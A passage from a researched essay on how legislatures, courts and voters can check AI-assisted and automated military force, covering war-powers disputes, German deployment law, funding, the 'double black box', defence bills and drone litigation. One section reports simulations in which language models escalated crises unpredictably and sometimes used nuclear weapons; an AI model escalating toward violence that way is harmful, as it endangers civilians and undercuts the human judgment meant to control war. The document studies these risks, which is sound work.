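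Both weaknesses are older than armed drones. Drones matter because the clock depends on the word "hostilities", which the law does not define. A 1973 House report used the word broadly, to include a confrontation in which no shots had been fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Two years later, lawyers for the State and Defense departments told Congress that it generally meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. On that reading, an attack on people who cannot shoot back might not count as hostilities.

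### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing the forces of the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi, who was threatening to massacre his opponents in Benghazi. The UN Security Council had authorised the operation, but Congress had not. On 4 April American forces handed the lead to NATO and moved into a supporting role. They mostly provided refuelling and surveillance, but also carried out some strikes on air defences and some Predator drone strikes. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional authorisation ran out on 20 May, and the operation continued.

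Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, defended this to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as the State Department's legal adviser. He argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because four things were limited: the mission, the exposure of American troops, the risk of serious escalation and the military means. *John Yoo is to Guantanamo What Harold Koh is to Libya* (2011), a hostile blog post, quotes the sentence in which he listed these limits. On exposure, he said that no Americans had died, none faced a significant threat, and none were exchanging fire with the enemy. He added that earlier administrations had not applied the 60-day rule in Lebanon, Grenada or Somalia, where Americans plainly fought.

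Some leading legislators agreed with Koh. John Kerry, who chaired the committee, had already said that "No American is being shot at." Under Koh's test, the danger American weapons posed to Libyans counted only indirectly, through the limits on the mission and the means.

Senator Richard Lugar put the best objection to Koh in a written question. The 1973 House report said its drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered it somewhat broader. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, replied that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for the purposes of international law. If every armed conflict also counts as hostilities, that answer concedes that there were hostilities in Libya. The title of Chesney (2011), *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, indicates that the law professor Robert Chesney thought Koh had a good reply to another objection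 but was struggling with this one. Koh could say that the two terms serve different purposes, since the law of armed conflict protects people on a battlefield while the Resolution divides power between Congress and the president. But the drafters compared the terms directly when they chose the broader one, which counts against that reply.

Government lawyers disagreed too. The blog emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* relays a report by the journalist Charlie Savage that President Obama had overruled lawyers at the Justice and Defense departments. Koh accepted that Congress could generally set a 60-day limit, but disputed what the law covered. Congress did not settle the matter. On 24 June the House voted down a resolution to authorise the operation and then a bill to restrict its funding.

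### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs, and killed 11 people. Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized hostilities ran out on 3 November. By then similar strikes had killed more than 60 people. *The Washington Post* reported that T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department office that interprets the law for the executive, had told legislators that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official explained that drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for anyone in the boats to endanger Americans.

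The administration had already told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, so it faced the same problem Lugar had raised in 2011. It also had a weaker case than Koh. In Libya the United States was supporting allies under a UN mandate, whereas in the Caribbean it chose the targets and did all the killing. The risk of escalation did not stay small either, since American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The claim about the boats therefore rested mainly on the safety of the Americans involved.

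Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, objected that on this reading a president could use drones or long-range missiles against anyone unable to shoot back without ever triggering the Resolution's time limit. The administration's best answer is that Congress passed the Resolution after a war that had killed about 58,000 Americans, many of them conscripts, and may have cared most about preventing that from happening again. However, the law's stated purpose is to ensure that Congress and the president decide together, and a president can start a war without putting American troops at risk.

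Congress could have stopped the US strikes on alleged drug boats regardless of how "hostilities" was defined in the War Powers Resolution, but in October 2025 the Senate rejected a measure to do so by 51 votes to 48.

### Laws that count soldiers

Several laws restrain a government's use of force based on how many people it sends or puts in danger. That number used to be a reasonable measure of a war's size, because a big war required a big army. It is a much poorer measure when machines do the fighting, because a government can then kill people on the other side while sending few of its own.

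| Rule | What it counts | Effect of replacing soldiers with machines |
|---|---|---|
| The 60-day clock, as officials read it in 2011 and 2025 | Danger to American forces, among other things | The clock may never start |
| War Powers report on reinforcements | "Numbers" that substantially enlarge combat forces in a foreign country | It is unclear whether a machine adds to the number |
| War Powers rule on helping foreign armies | "Members" of the armed forces assigned to them | Lending drones without crews might not count |
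| Congress's 2004 limit for Colombia | 800 American military personnel | Drones flown from elsewhere would not count |

A legislature can regulate force by criteria other than the risk to its soldiers. The War Powers Resolution already requires a report when forces equipped for combat enter another country's territory, airspace or waters. An armed drone might qualify, but that report does not trigger the Resolution's 60-day limit, and the rule does not cover strikes on boats in international waters. In 2021, Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed defining hostilities as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against American forces, including force used remotely or intermittently. Their bill, which Congress did not pass, would have covered the boat strikes and probably the Predator strikes in Libya.

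The War Powers Resolution covers wars, not policing, so it would not help the fifty thousand people in the square. The closest American rule is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The Act should apply even when no soldier is in danger, because a president who sent the army's drones would still be using the army. But the Insurrection Act authorizes him to use the armed forces this way in some emergencies and lets him judge whether one exists.

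### The German parliament's veto

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house, before it sends armed forces into an armed operation. If the Bundestag does not act, the forces stay at home. Under a 2005 law, the government must tell the Bundestag where it wants to send them, for how long, at what cost and with what capabilities. Members can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and they can withdraw their consent later. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to tie a deployment in the campaign that followed the September 11 attacks to a vote of confidence, which he won with two votes more than he needed.

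However, the 2005 law also defines a deployment by whether German soldiers take part in an armed operation, or whether the government should expect them to. It requires the government to state the maximum number of soldiers, but not of machines. A mandate for 300 soldiers could therefore cover 30 drones or 3,000, unless members insisted on a limit in the description of capabilities.

The law would probably cover a deployment with no troops abroad if a German crew flew the drones from a base at home, because the crew would be soldiers taking part in an armed operation. An autonomous weapon is a harder case, since the soldiers who launch it may have finished their work before it attacks anyone. The court has not ruled on a weapon without a crew, but its past rulings favour the Bundestag. In 2008 it held that the government should have sought consent for German crews on unarmed surveillance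 aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war, and it said that doubtful cases should be resolved in parliament's favour. The constitutional rule also concerns armed forces, a term that can include their equipment.

Speed is a more definite weakness. If danger is imminent, the government may act first and seek the Bundestag's approval afterwards. In 2015 the court ruled that the government only had to inform members about an evacuation from Libya that had ended before the Bundestag could vote. That is sensible for a short rescue, but a machine attack could also end within an afternoon, leaving the Bundestag nothing to veto. The court could still examine whether the danger had been real.

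### The power of the purse

A president needs a new law to get money, so Congress can stop him by refusing it, without the two-thirds majority it would need to override a veto. That power has worked fairly well against the Pentagon's drone plans. The administration asked for $53.6 billion for drones through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee instead put $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them into its ordinary spending bill. The House committee called the administration's approach "risky and uncoordinated".

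The start-up money for Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command also depended on the reconciliation bill, which was in doubt by late October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). The Pentagon was operating on a temporary budget that ran to 11 December and barred most new programmes. These fights were mainly about the size of the budget and who controls it. The Senate committee was willing to pay for some autonomous weapons.

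A legislature can use its control of funding more effectively to stop the purchase of machines than to stop their use. Soldiers must be paid every month, and the US Constitution allows Congress to fund an army for no more than two years at a time. If a legislature stopped paying the battalion of six hundred, many of the soldiers would soon look for other work. The four hundred machines would need only electricity, spare parts and a few dozen paid technicians, and a president might find money for those elsewhere. To have much effect, a legislature therefore has to cut off funding before the machines are delivered. That can be difficult when one Congress provides large sums in advance. By the end of September 2026, the Pentagon had committed $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion that a 2025 law had given it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

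Congress can also attach conditions to money. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported that in early December Democrats were demanding that the next temporary budget bar spending on offensive operations against Iran, while allowing self-defence. Such a condition applies to drone strikes as well as invasions.

### The double black box

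Before legislators can cut off money or change the law, they have to find out what the government is doing. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI puts national security decisions inside a "double black box". The outer box is official secrecy, and the inner one is the software, whose users and programmers generally can't see why it reached a result. Officials could already refuse to explain a decision because it was secret, and with AI they may be unable to explain it even to someone with clearance.

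In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks describes how the two black boxes, government secrecy and opaque software, make each other worse. To judge whether a secret operation was lawful, an overseer has to know whether the software behind it complied with the law. To judge whether it was wise, they need to know how good the software's predictions were, and to assign blame, they need to know who answers for its errors. Deeks thinks secrecy encourages careless work and groupthink even among honest officials, so outsiders have to check their work.

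In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) explains that Congress may not know which incidents to investigate because it may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether AI helped to write an intelligence report. The unanswered questions about the school in Minab are of this kind. Government lawyers have to approve an operation beforehand, but they struggle to trace the data used to train a system, especially if a contractor trained it.

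Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, usually have access to secret information, but they still cannot find out why an opaque system chose a target. They can learn a good deal without knowing that. The Pentagon's inspector general discovered that the programme for reducing civilian harm had decayed by looking at its staff, money and meetings. Inspectors general also depend on the president's tolerance, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

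Deeks's main remedy is a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law. That law requires the president to approve each operation in writing and notify Congress's intelligence committees. She would also have the executive report its uses of AI to Congress, sometimes through notices like those required by the War Powers Resolution, and she would keep AI out of nuclear command. A joint committee on AI with permanent staff would give legislators their own experts. Within the executive, she wants lawyers involved when officials choose a system and its data, several agencies to review risky tools, and possibly an independent board with access to secrets. She also expects some help from allies, state governments and technology companies, because the federal government needs their cooperation.

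Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, supports most of this but doubts that the notices would work. Covert operations and troop deployments are separate events that can each be reported, but software that supports commanders runs all day and produces a stream of results that legislators may lack the expertise to assess. Congress could partly avoid this problem by requiring notice when the military first uses a system for a new purpose, such as recommending people as targets, instead of whenever the system produces a result. Patel also fears that public explanations would become boilerplate, and she sees little reason to rely on companies that promote military AI and resist regulation. Her own proposals include published summaries of the most consequential systems and minimum staffing for internal watchdogs.

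Deeks also points out that legislators may not be very curious, since both parties want AI to help win a contest with China. Better information would not solve that problem.

The companies have since become harder for Congress to question. When contractors build and maintain a weapon, their engineers know things that soldiers used to know. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering Congress and to withhold anything it considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The order covers tens of thousands of businesses and is not specific to AI. Congress can still issue subpoenas, and executive privilege has limits, but a war can end before the courts settle a dispute over those limits.

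### AI advice on whether to fight

Deeks expects AI to take "a seat in the Situation Room", where presidents manage crises. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will defer to AI advice. That concerns legislators too, because they have to judge the leaders' reasons for war.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each play all eight countries in a series of crisis simulations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of 21 simulated crises. In both experiments the models made the decisions themselves and no lives were at risk, so experiments of this kind can't show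 how much a president would follow a model's advice in a real crisis.

A more ordinary worry for a legislature is that a forecast from a single model would contain no record of disagreement among analysts. Before Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, it received an intelligence estimate in which the State Department's analysts recorded their dissent about Iraq's nuclear programme, though few senators seem to have read the full document. Congress could require a second model, or a team of analysts, to argue the other side before a president relies on the first model's forecast.

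Sometimes no leader would ask for advice at all. Like Erskine and Miller, Deeks warns that automated cyber tools could start a war that nobody chose. A report within 48 hours would come too late to prevent that, and a missile shield that fires within 90 seconds leaves no time for a vote. Legislators can control such systems only by deciding in advance what the systems may do.

### The defence bills of 2026

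Congress tried to write some of those rules into the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2027 financial year, the annual law that sets defence policy. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, including its review process, into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

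Much of the text came from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and part of it from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive, by stopping the Pentagon from removing humans from the process of killing. That slightly overstates its effect. The amendment would make it harder for the Pentagon to weaken its policy, but that policy never required a person to approve each target. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would have to test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

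The records would help Congress most. If a system chose the school, an investigator could use them to learn why without relying on whoever approved the strike. Supervision and manual control address the danger that people delegate the decision to a system and nobody really decides, but they do little to restrain a president whose operators want to obey him.

The House narrowly passed its own bill on 22 July. MeriTalk reported that it would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. Neither bill would end the fighting with Iran, although many Democrats wanted that. Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July because of Iran and the size of the budget, which delayed rules that their own members had written. Kelly himself had voted against the bill in committee.

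In early December Congress still had no final act. Staff from the two committees had been negotiating since September, and the bills would expire on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets. Democrats won both houses in November, which puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, where he could try again if the text isn't enacted. He would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign even a compromise. Trump vetoed the defence act for 2021, and Congress overrode the veto.

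## Can courts review a killing that a machine helped to decide?

Courts can review such a killing, but American judges have mostly refused to when it happened abroad. Courts in Israel and Germany have gone further. No court appears to have ruled yet on a death in which AI chose or recommended the target, so the closest cases are about drones with human pilots.

### Who may sue

In August 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a court to bar the American government from killing his son Anwar unless Anwar posed a concrete, specific and imminent threat that only killing him could stop. Anwar was a preacher and US citizen hiding in Yemen. The government regarded him as a leader of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, and newspapers had reported that he was on kill lists at the CIA and a military command.

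In December 2010, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, partly because Nasser lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A father can sue for an adult son only if the son cannot come to court himself and the father is dedicated to the son's interests. Nasser met neither condition, according to Georgetown Law's summary of the ruling, *al-Aulaqi v. Obama (D.D.C. Dec. 7, 2010) (dismissing suit)*. The government had told Bates that it could not lawfully kill Anwar if he surrendered peacefully, and Anwar had said in a video that he would never surrender.

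*The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (Opinio Juris, 2010) objected that a president could escape court review for every other American by keeping their targeting secret. A person who does not know he is on a target list has no reason to surrender or sue.

A lawsuit over an alleged American kill list shows how hard it is for people who believe they are targets to get a court to review the decision. Leaked documents revealed that SKYNET, an American programme that searched phone records for behaviour typical of al-Qaeda couriers, had picked out Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He sued in 2017 together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in Syria. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because a match in SKYNET did not show that he was on a kill list. She let Kareem's claim go ahead, then dismissed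 it in 2019 after the government invoked state secrets. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States had attacked him, and neither man found out whether he had been a target. A software supplier can get a court to hear its case more easily because it can point to lost business, as Anthropic could when it sued the Pentagon in 2026.

### "Political" questions

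American judges will not decide political questions, which are those that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress, or that judges have no workable standard for answering. Bates thought Nasser's suit raised several. He would have had to decide how deeply Anwar was involved in terrorism, whether Anwar's group belonged to the enemy that Congress had authorised the president to fight, how imminent the threat was and whether anything short of killing would stop it. Nasser conceded that no judge could decide these questions in real time and proposed that a court review any attack afterwards, but Bates refused that too. Bates called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling". He asked why the government needs a judge's approval to tap the communications of an American overseas when, by its own account, no judge may examine its decision to kill him.

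He was following a ruling by the D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, which had just rejected a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory. American missiles destroyed the factory in 1998 because the US government believed it was helping to make chemical weapons. Under that ruling, judges may decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether an attack was wise or rested on a mistake.

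That rule produced its harshest result in a case from Khashamir, a village in Yemen. In August 2012 an imam, Salem bin Ali Jaber, preached there against al-Qaeda. Five days later three strangers asked to see him, and he took along Waleed bin Ali Jaber, one of the village's two policemen, for protection. Four missiles killed all five men. The family alleged that the Americans did not know who the strangers were and had targeted them because of a suspicious pattern in their metadata, in what is called a signature strike. A Yemeni security official later offered a relative $100,000 and said the money came from the American government, but he retracted that statement when the family asked for it in writing.

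In *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the ruling that dismissed the family's case over a drone strike. The family had argued that the strike was unnecessary and too dangerous to bystanders, and she held that no court could agree without deciding that the attack was a mistake. In a separate opinion, she criticized the precedent she had applied. She thought it was sensible for a single strike on a rare threat, but inadequate for a standard procedure that officials would repeat hundreds or thousands of times. "If judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" she asked. She found little oversight inside the executive and called oversight by Congress "a joke". She concluded that only the president and Congress could set clear rules for drone strikes and for accountability.

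Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, agreed that the court had followed precedent but thought it was wrong to refuse the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, according to the American Society of International Law.

Brown's distinction matters more for software than for pilots. A program that scores people by their phone contacts and movements is a clear example of a standard procedure, because it applies the same calculation to everyone. A judge could ask whether the law permits the army to kill anyone who scores above 80, without second-guessing a commander's decision on a particular night. That looks more like a question of legal authority. Government lawyers would answer that choosing 80 rather than 90 is a military judgment, and under current precedent they might well win.

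The rule also gives governments a reason to kill rather than capture. American courts do hear cases from prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, because the Constitution expressly gives judges a role in detention. Brown observed that a drone strike spares the government a trial and the appeals that follow.

### No remedy, and no evidence

An American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi on 30 September 2011, along with Samir Khan, another American in the same vehicle. Two weeks later a strike aimed at someone else killed Anwar's teenage son, Abdulrahman. Their families sued Leon Panetta, who had run the CIA, and other officials for damages.

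In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed with Bates and ruled that she could hear the case. She wrote that the power to wage war does not let officials take a citizen's life without due process or any review by a judge. She still dismissed the case. The families accused the officials only of carelessness towards Khan and Abdulrahman, which does not violate the Constitution. Anwar's family had a plausible claim, but they had no legal way to collect damages for it. The Supreme Court had allowed a suit of this type against federal officers in *Bivens* (1971), but since 1980 it had refused to extend that ruling to new situations. Collyer left it to Congress to create a remedy.

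She therefore did not decide whether qualified immunity applied, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. An official who relied on new targeting software could benefit from that defence, since no earlier case would closely resemble theirs. Collyer also rejected a claim that the strikes were unreasonable seizures, because drones are built to kill and cannot seize anyone. On that reasoning, a government can avoid such a claim by using a machine that cannot take prisoners.

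Collyer had ordered the government to show her its classified reasons in private, and it refused. She complained of its "truculent opposition" and relied instead on public records, chiefly from the case of a man who had tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit and named Anwar as the person who instructed him. She wrote that without those records, she would have let the suit continue.

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, even if the case cannot continue without it. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of an air force bomber in 1948, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the air force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. A daughter of one of the dead men found it decades later. It described an engine fire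 and neglected maintenance, and the families saw no real secrets in it. Government lawyers could make the same claim about a targeting system's error log. But secrecy does not have to end a case. In the Guantanamo cases, judges read classified intelligence.

### Courts that gave an answer

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a petition that two human rights groups had filed nearly five years earlier against the army's targeted killings. It rejected the government's argument that judges should not decide the matter, and held that it could not say in advance that all such killings were lawful or that all were unlawful. The court treated members of Palestinian armed groups as civilians, whom the army may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ruling, the army must have well-founded information about the person, must arrest him if feasible, and must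 not cause excessive harm to bystanders. An independent body must investigate afterwards whether the army identified the right person and acted lawfully, and in suitable cases the state should compensate innocent victims.

The judgment led to at least one serious inquiry, by a commission the government appointed in 2008 to examine the 2002 bombing that killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and more than a dozen civilians. The commission reported in 2011 that faulty intelligence had led to disproportionate harm, but that nobody had committed a crime. Compliance with the judgment is harder to assess. The newspaper *Haaretz* reported in 2008, from leaked army documents, that officers had planned killings where an arrest might have been possible. The army said it had acted lawfully.

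A rule that requires an inquiry into each death is also harder to carry out when there are many deaths. If one investigator reviewed one person a day, 220 days a year, reviewing the 37,000 names that Israeli officers said Lavender had marked would take about 168 years. A hundred investigators would need under two years, so a determined government could do it, but only if the army kept the evidence for every name.

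German courts considered the case brought by the family from Khashamir. Signals for American drones pass through a satellite relay at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, and the family argued that Germany had to protect people from the strikes this made possible. A court in Münster partly agreed. According to German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), in March 2019 the court found signs that earlier strikes in Yemen had broken international law. It ordered the German government to make sure that the United States used Ramstein lawfully. Rešlová's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* reports that a higher court in Leipzig then ruled that the government had already done enough.

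The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025, but it held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty requires a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). The family had not met these conditions. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) noted that the court had never before accepted the possibility of such a duty in a case set entirely abroad, and called it regrettable that the ruling gave judges so little power to check the government's reading of international law.

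Software could make the German condition easier to prove. One bad strike by a pilot may be an accident, but a program that misclassifies a behaviour will keep doing so until someone corrects it. A claimant who obtained the program's error rates would have good evidence of a systematic violation.

### Proving what the officer knew

Criminal courts have to establish what a defendant knew or intended. Suppose that an officer approves names from a list and knows, as Israeli officers alleged about Lavender, that one in ten is wrong. For any single name, he is aware of a 10% chance of killing the wrong person. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* names is wrong is

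1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that the list includes at least one innocent person is about 88% for 20 names and more than 99.99% for 100. The officer can be practically certain that he will approve the killing of someone innocent without suspecting that any particular person on the list is innocent.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor who charges the officer over one death can show only that he knew of a 10% chance of error. The case against the commander who accepted that error rate for the whole campaign is stronger, because he could foresee the total number of mistaken deaths. He would reply that he was trying to hit militants, and that honest mistakes in war are not crimes. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a broader test of intent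 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo, accepting recklessness towards civilians as enough.

A court may also need to know why the software picked somebody. Joseph Chapa warns that a small change in the input can produce a very different output, which makes this difficult, but investigators can use the same property as a test. They restore the exact version of the program and the data it had on the day, and confirm that it gives the same score. They then change one fact at a time. If removing a single phone call lowers the score from 91 to 40, the call was decisive, and the judge can ask whether it was a good enough reason to kill a man. Investigators can't run this test if the army has updated the program and deleted the old version. The test may also explain little when a large model weighs thousands of details together, because changing any one of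 them might barely affect the score.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could be held responsible for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He ruled out the programmers because they may have warned that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong target, and because they cannot predict the choices of a system that learns. The commander did not choose the target either, and punishing him seems less fair the more autonomous the machine is. Sparrow thought punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

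The usual reply to Sparrow is that the commander answers for choosing to use the weapon, and this has more support in law than his argument suggests. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes it a war crime to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses, though the United States has not joined the protocol. A court could convict a commander on that basis without deciding anything about the machine's choices. Command responsibility is less useful, because it punishes superiors for crimes their subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Neither rule resolves the cases where the weapon's behaviour was unpredictable.

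A court can hold a state responsible for a killing without finding any individual guilty. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, after their superiors had told them that the three could set off a car bomb by pressing a button. The suspects were unarmed and had no detonator. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, because officials had planned the operation badly and passed on mistaken assessments as certainties. A judge could likewise accept that an officer honestly trusted a machine's faulty recommendation, and still hold the state liable for giving it to him.

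Suing the software's supplier is another option, though the Supreme Court gave military contractors a strong defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor escapes liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence fits the helicopter hatch at issue in *Boyle* better than a model whose behaviour nobody specified in detail.

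### Logs as evidence

A targeting system's log can be better evidence than soldiers' testimony, because it can record, to the second, what the sensors detected and what the operator did. But the army owns the log and decides what goes into it, so its value as evidence depends on what the law requires of the army.

| What the law would have to require | What a judge could then find out |
|---|---|
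| The army keeps the program's exact version, settings and input data | Whether investigators can reproduce the recommendation |
| The system records its score, the cut-off and any warning it gave | Whether the strike followed the army's own rules |
| The system records what the operator saw, for how long, and what else they opened | Whether anyone really checked the target |
| A court or inspector receives a sealed copy within hours | Whether anyone altered the record |
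| The judge may read the log in private and appoint an expert to test the program | Whether a claim of secrecy is genuine |

The law would also need a penalty for missing records, because otherwise an army would be better off losing an incriminating record than handing it over. Judges can already presume that a party who destroys evidence did so because it was damaging. A statute could apply that presumption whenever the government fails to produce a log. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would require some of these records, but they would help a bereaved family only if a court agreed to hear the family's case.

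Even a complete log shows only the information the system had. If outdated data caused the strike on the school in Minab, the log might show a flawless sequence of steps leading to a target listed as a "military site". The log would still help investigators find out who last checked that entry.

### Force at home

Judges have more power when the government kills inside the country. After the Ohio National Guard shot and killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, students asked federal courts to supervise the Guard's training, weapons and orders. The Supreme Court refused in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), a decision that Bates cited against Nasser al-Aulaqi. But a year later the Court let the families of the dead sue the governor and the guardsmen, and Ohio settled in 1979 for $675,000. Under these precedents, an American court would probably not dictate the design of a domestic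 drone force's software, but it could hear a lawsuit over a death the drones caused.

The legal standard is also stricter inside the United States. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that shooting a fleeing suspect is a seizure, and that police may do it only if they have good reason to think he threatens death or serious injury. That is hard to reconcile with Collyer's view that a drone cannot seize anyone. Judges can also act before anyone dies. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued. But such an order takes days or weeks, and the president in the example could clear his square in a night.

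A president who ordered an unlawful killing might be immune from prosecution even after leaving office. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this would protect a president who ordered commandos to assassinate a rival. The majority dismissed such examples as fearmongering but did not settle whether commanding troops is a core power. The immunity does not cover the people who carry out an order. If six hundred soldiers are ordered to clear a square, each has a reason to refuse because each risks prosecution. If machines clear it instead, prosecutors have only a few dozen technicians to charge, and the president could pardon them for any federal crime.

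Replacing soldiers with machines would also deprive prosecutors of witnesses. Officers who had received Yoon's orders in Seoul testified about them. If he had sent those orders to machines, prosecutors would have needed the logs, which his own office might have controlled.

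## Will the public object when its own soldiers do not die?

Voters sometimes object to wars in which no one on their own side dies. Surveys suggest that removing the risk to soldiers makes people only slightly more willing to support an attack, and that they still care about foreign civilians and peaceful alternatives. But a government can ignore their disapproval if it doesn't change how they vote, and voters can't object to attacks they never hear about.

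### Kant on who bears the cost of war

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a state is less likely to start a war if its citizens have to consent, because they would have to fight, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, so he can start a war as casually as he would hold a party and leave his diplomats to justify it.

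Kant's argument works only if the people who decide on a war also bear its burdens. It does not rely on their sympathy for foreigners. Two of his other proposals are also relevant to automated war. He wanted states to abolish standing armies in time, partly because paying men to kill or be killed uses them as machines in the hands of the state. He also wanted states to stop borrowing for wars, because easy credit makes it easy to fight. However, he would have denied the vote to servants, apprentices and women, so many of the people who bore the burdens of war would have had no say in it, even in his republic.

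Critics of drones have updated the argument. The military analyst Peter Singer warned that politicians who can avoid writing condolence letters will stop treating war as a serious matter (Walsh and Schulzke 2018, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*). John Kaag and Sarah Kreps called this a moral hazard. The term describes cases where people take bigger risks because someone else will bear the losses, as a fully insured driver might, and in a drone war those losses would fall on foreign civilians.

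### Do drones make people readier to fight?

Walsh and Schulzke tested these fears on Americans. In one experiment, participants read a mock news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. The researchers randomly varied whether the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Participants then rated the plan on a seven-point scale, from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking. The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and again on 1,202 people recruited online.

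In the representative sample, the odds of choosing "definitely attack", the strongest support for the plan, were 28% lower among people who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. This means that if 40% of the drone group had chosen it, about 32% of the paratrooper group would have done so. The gap was somewhat larger in the online sample. In neither sample did drones get clearly more support than crewed aircraft, probably because Americans had grown used to air wars in which hardly any pilots died.

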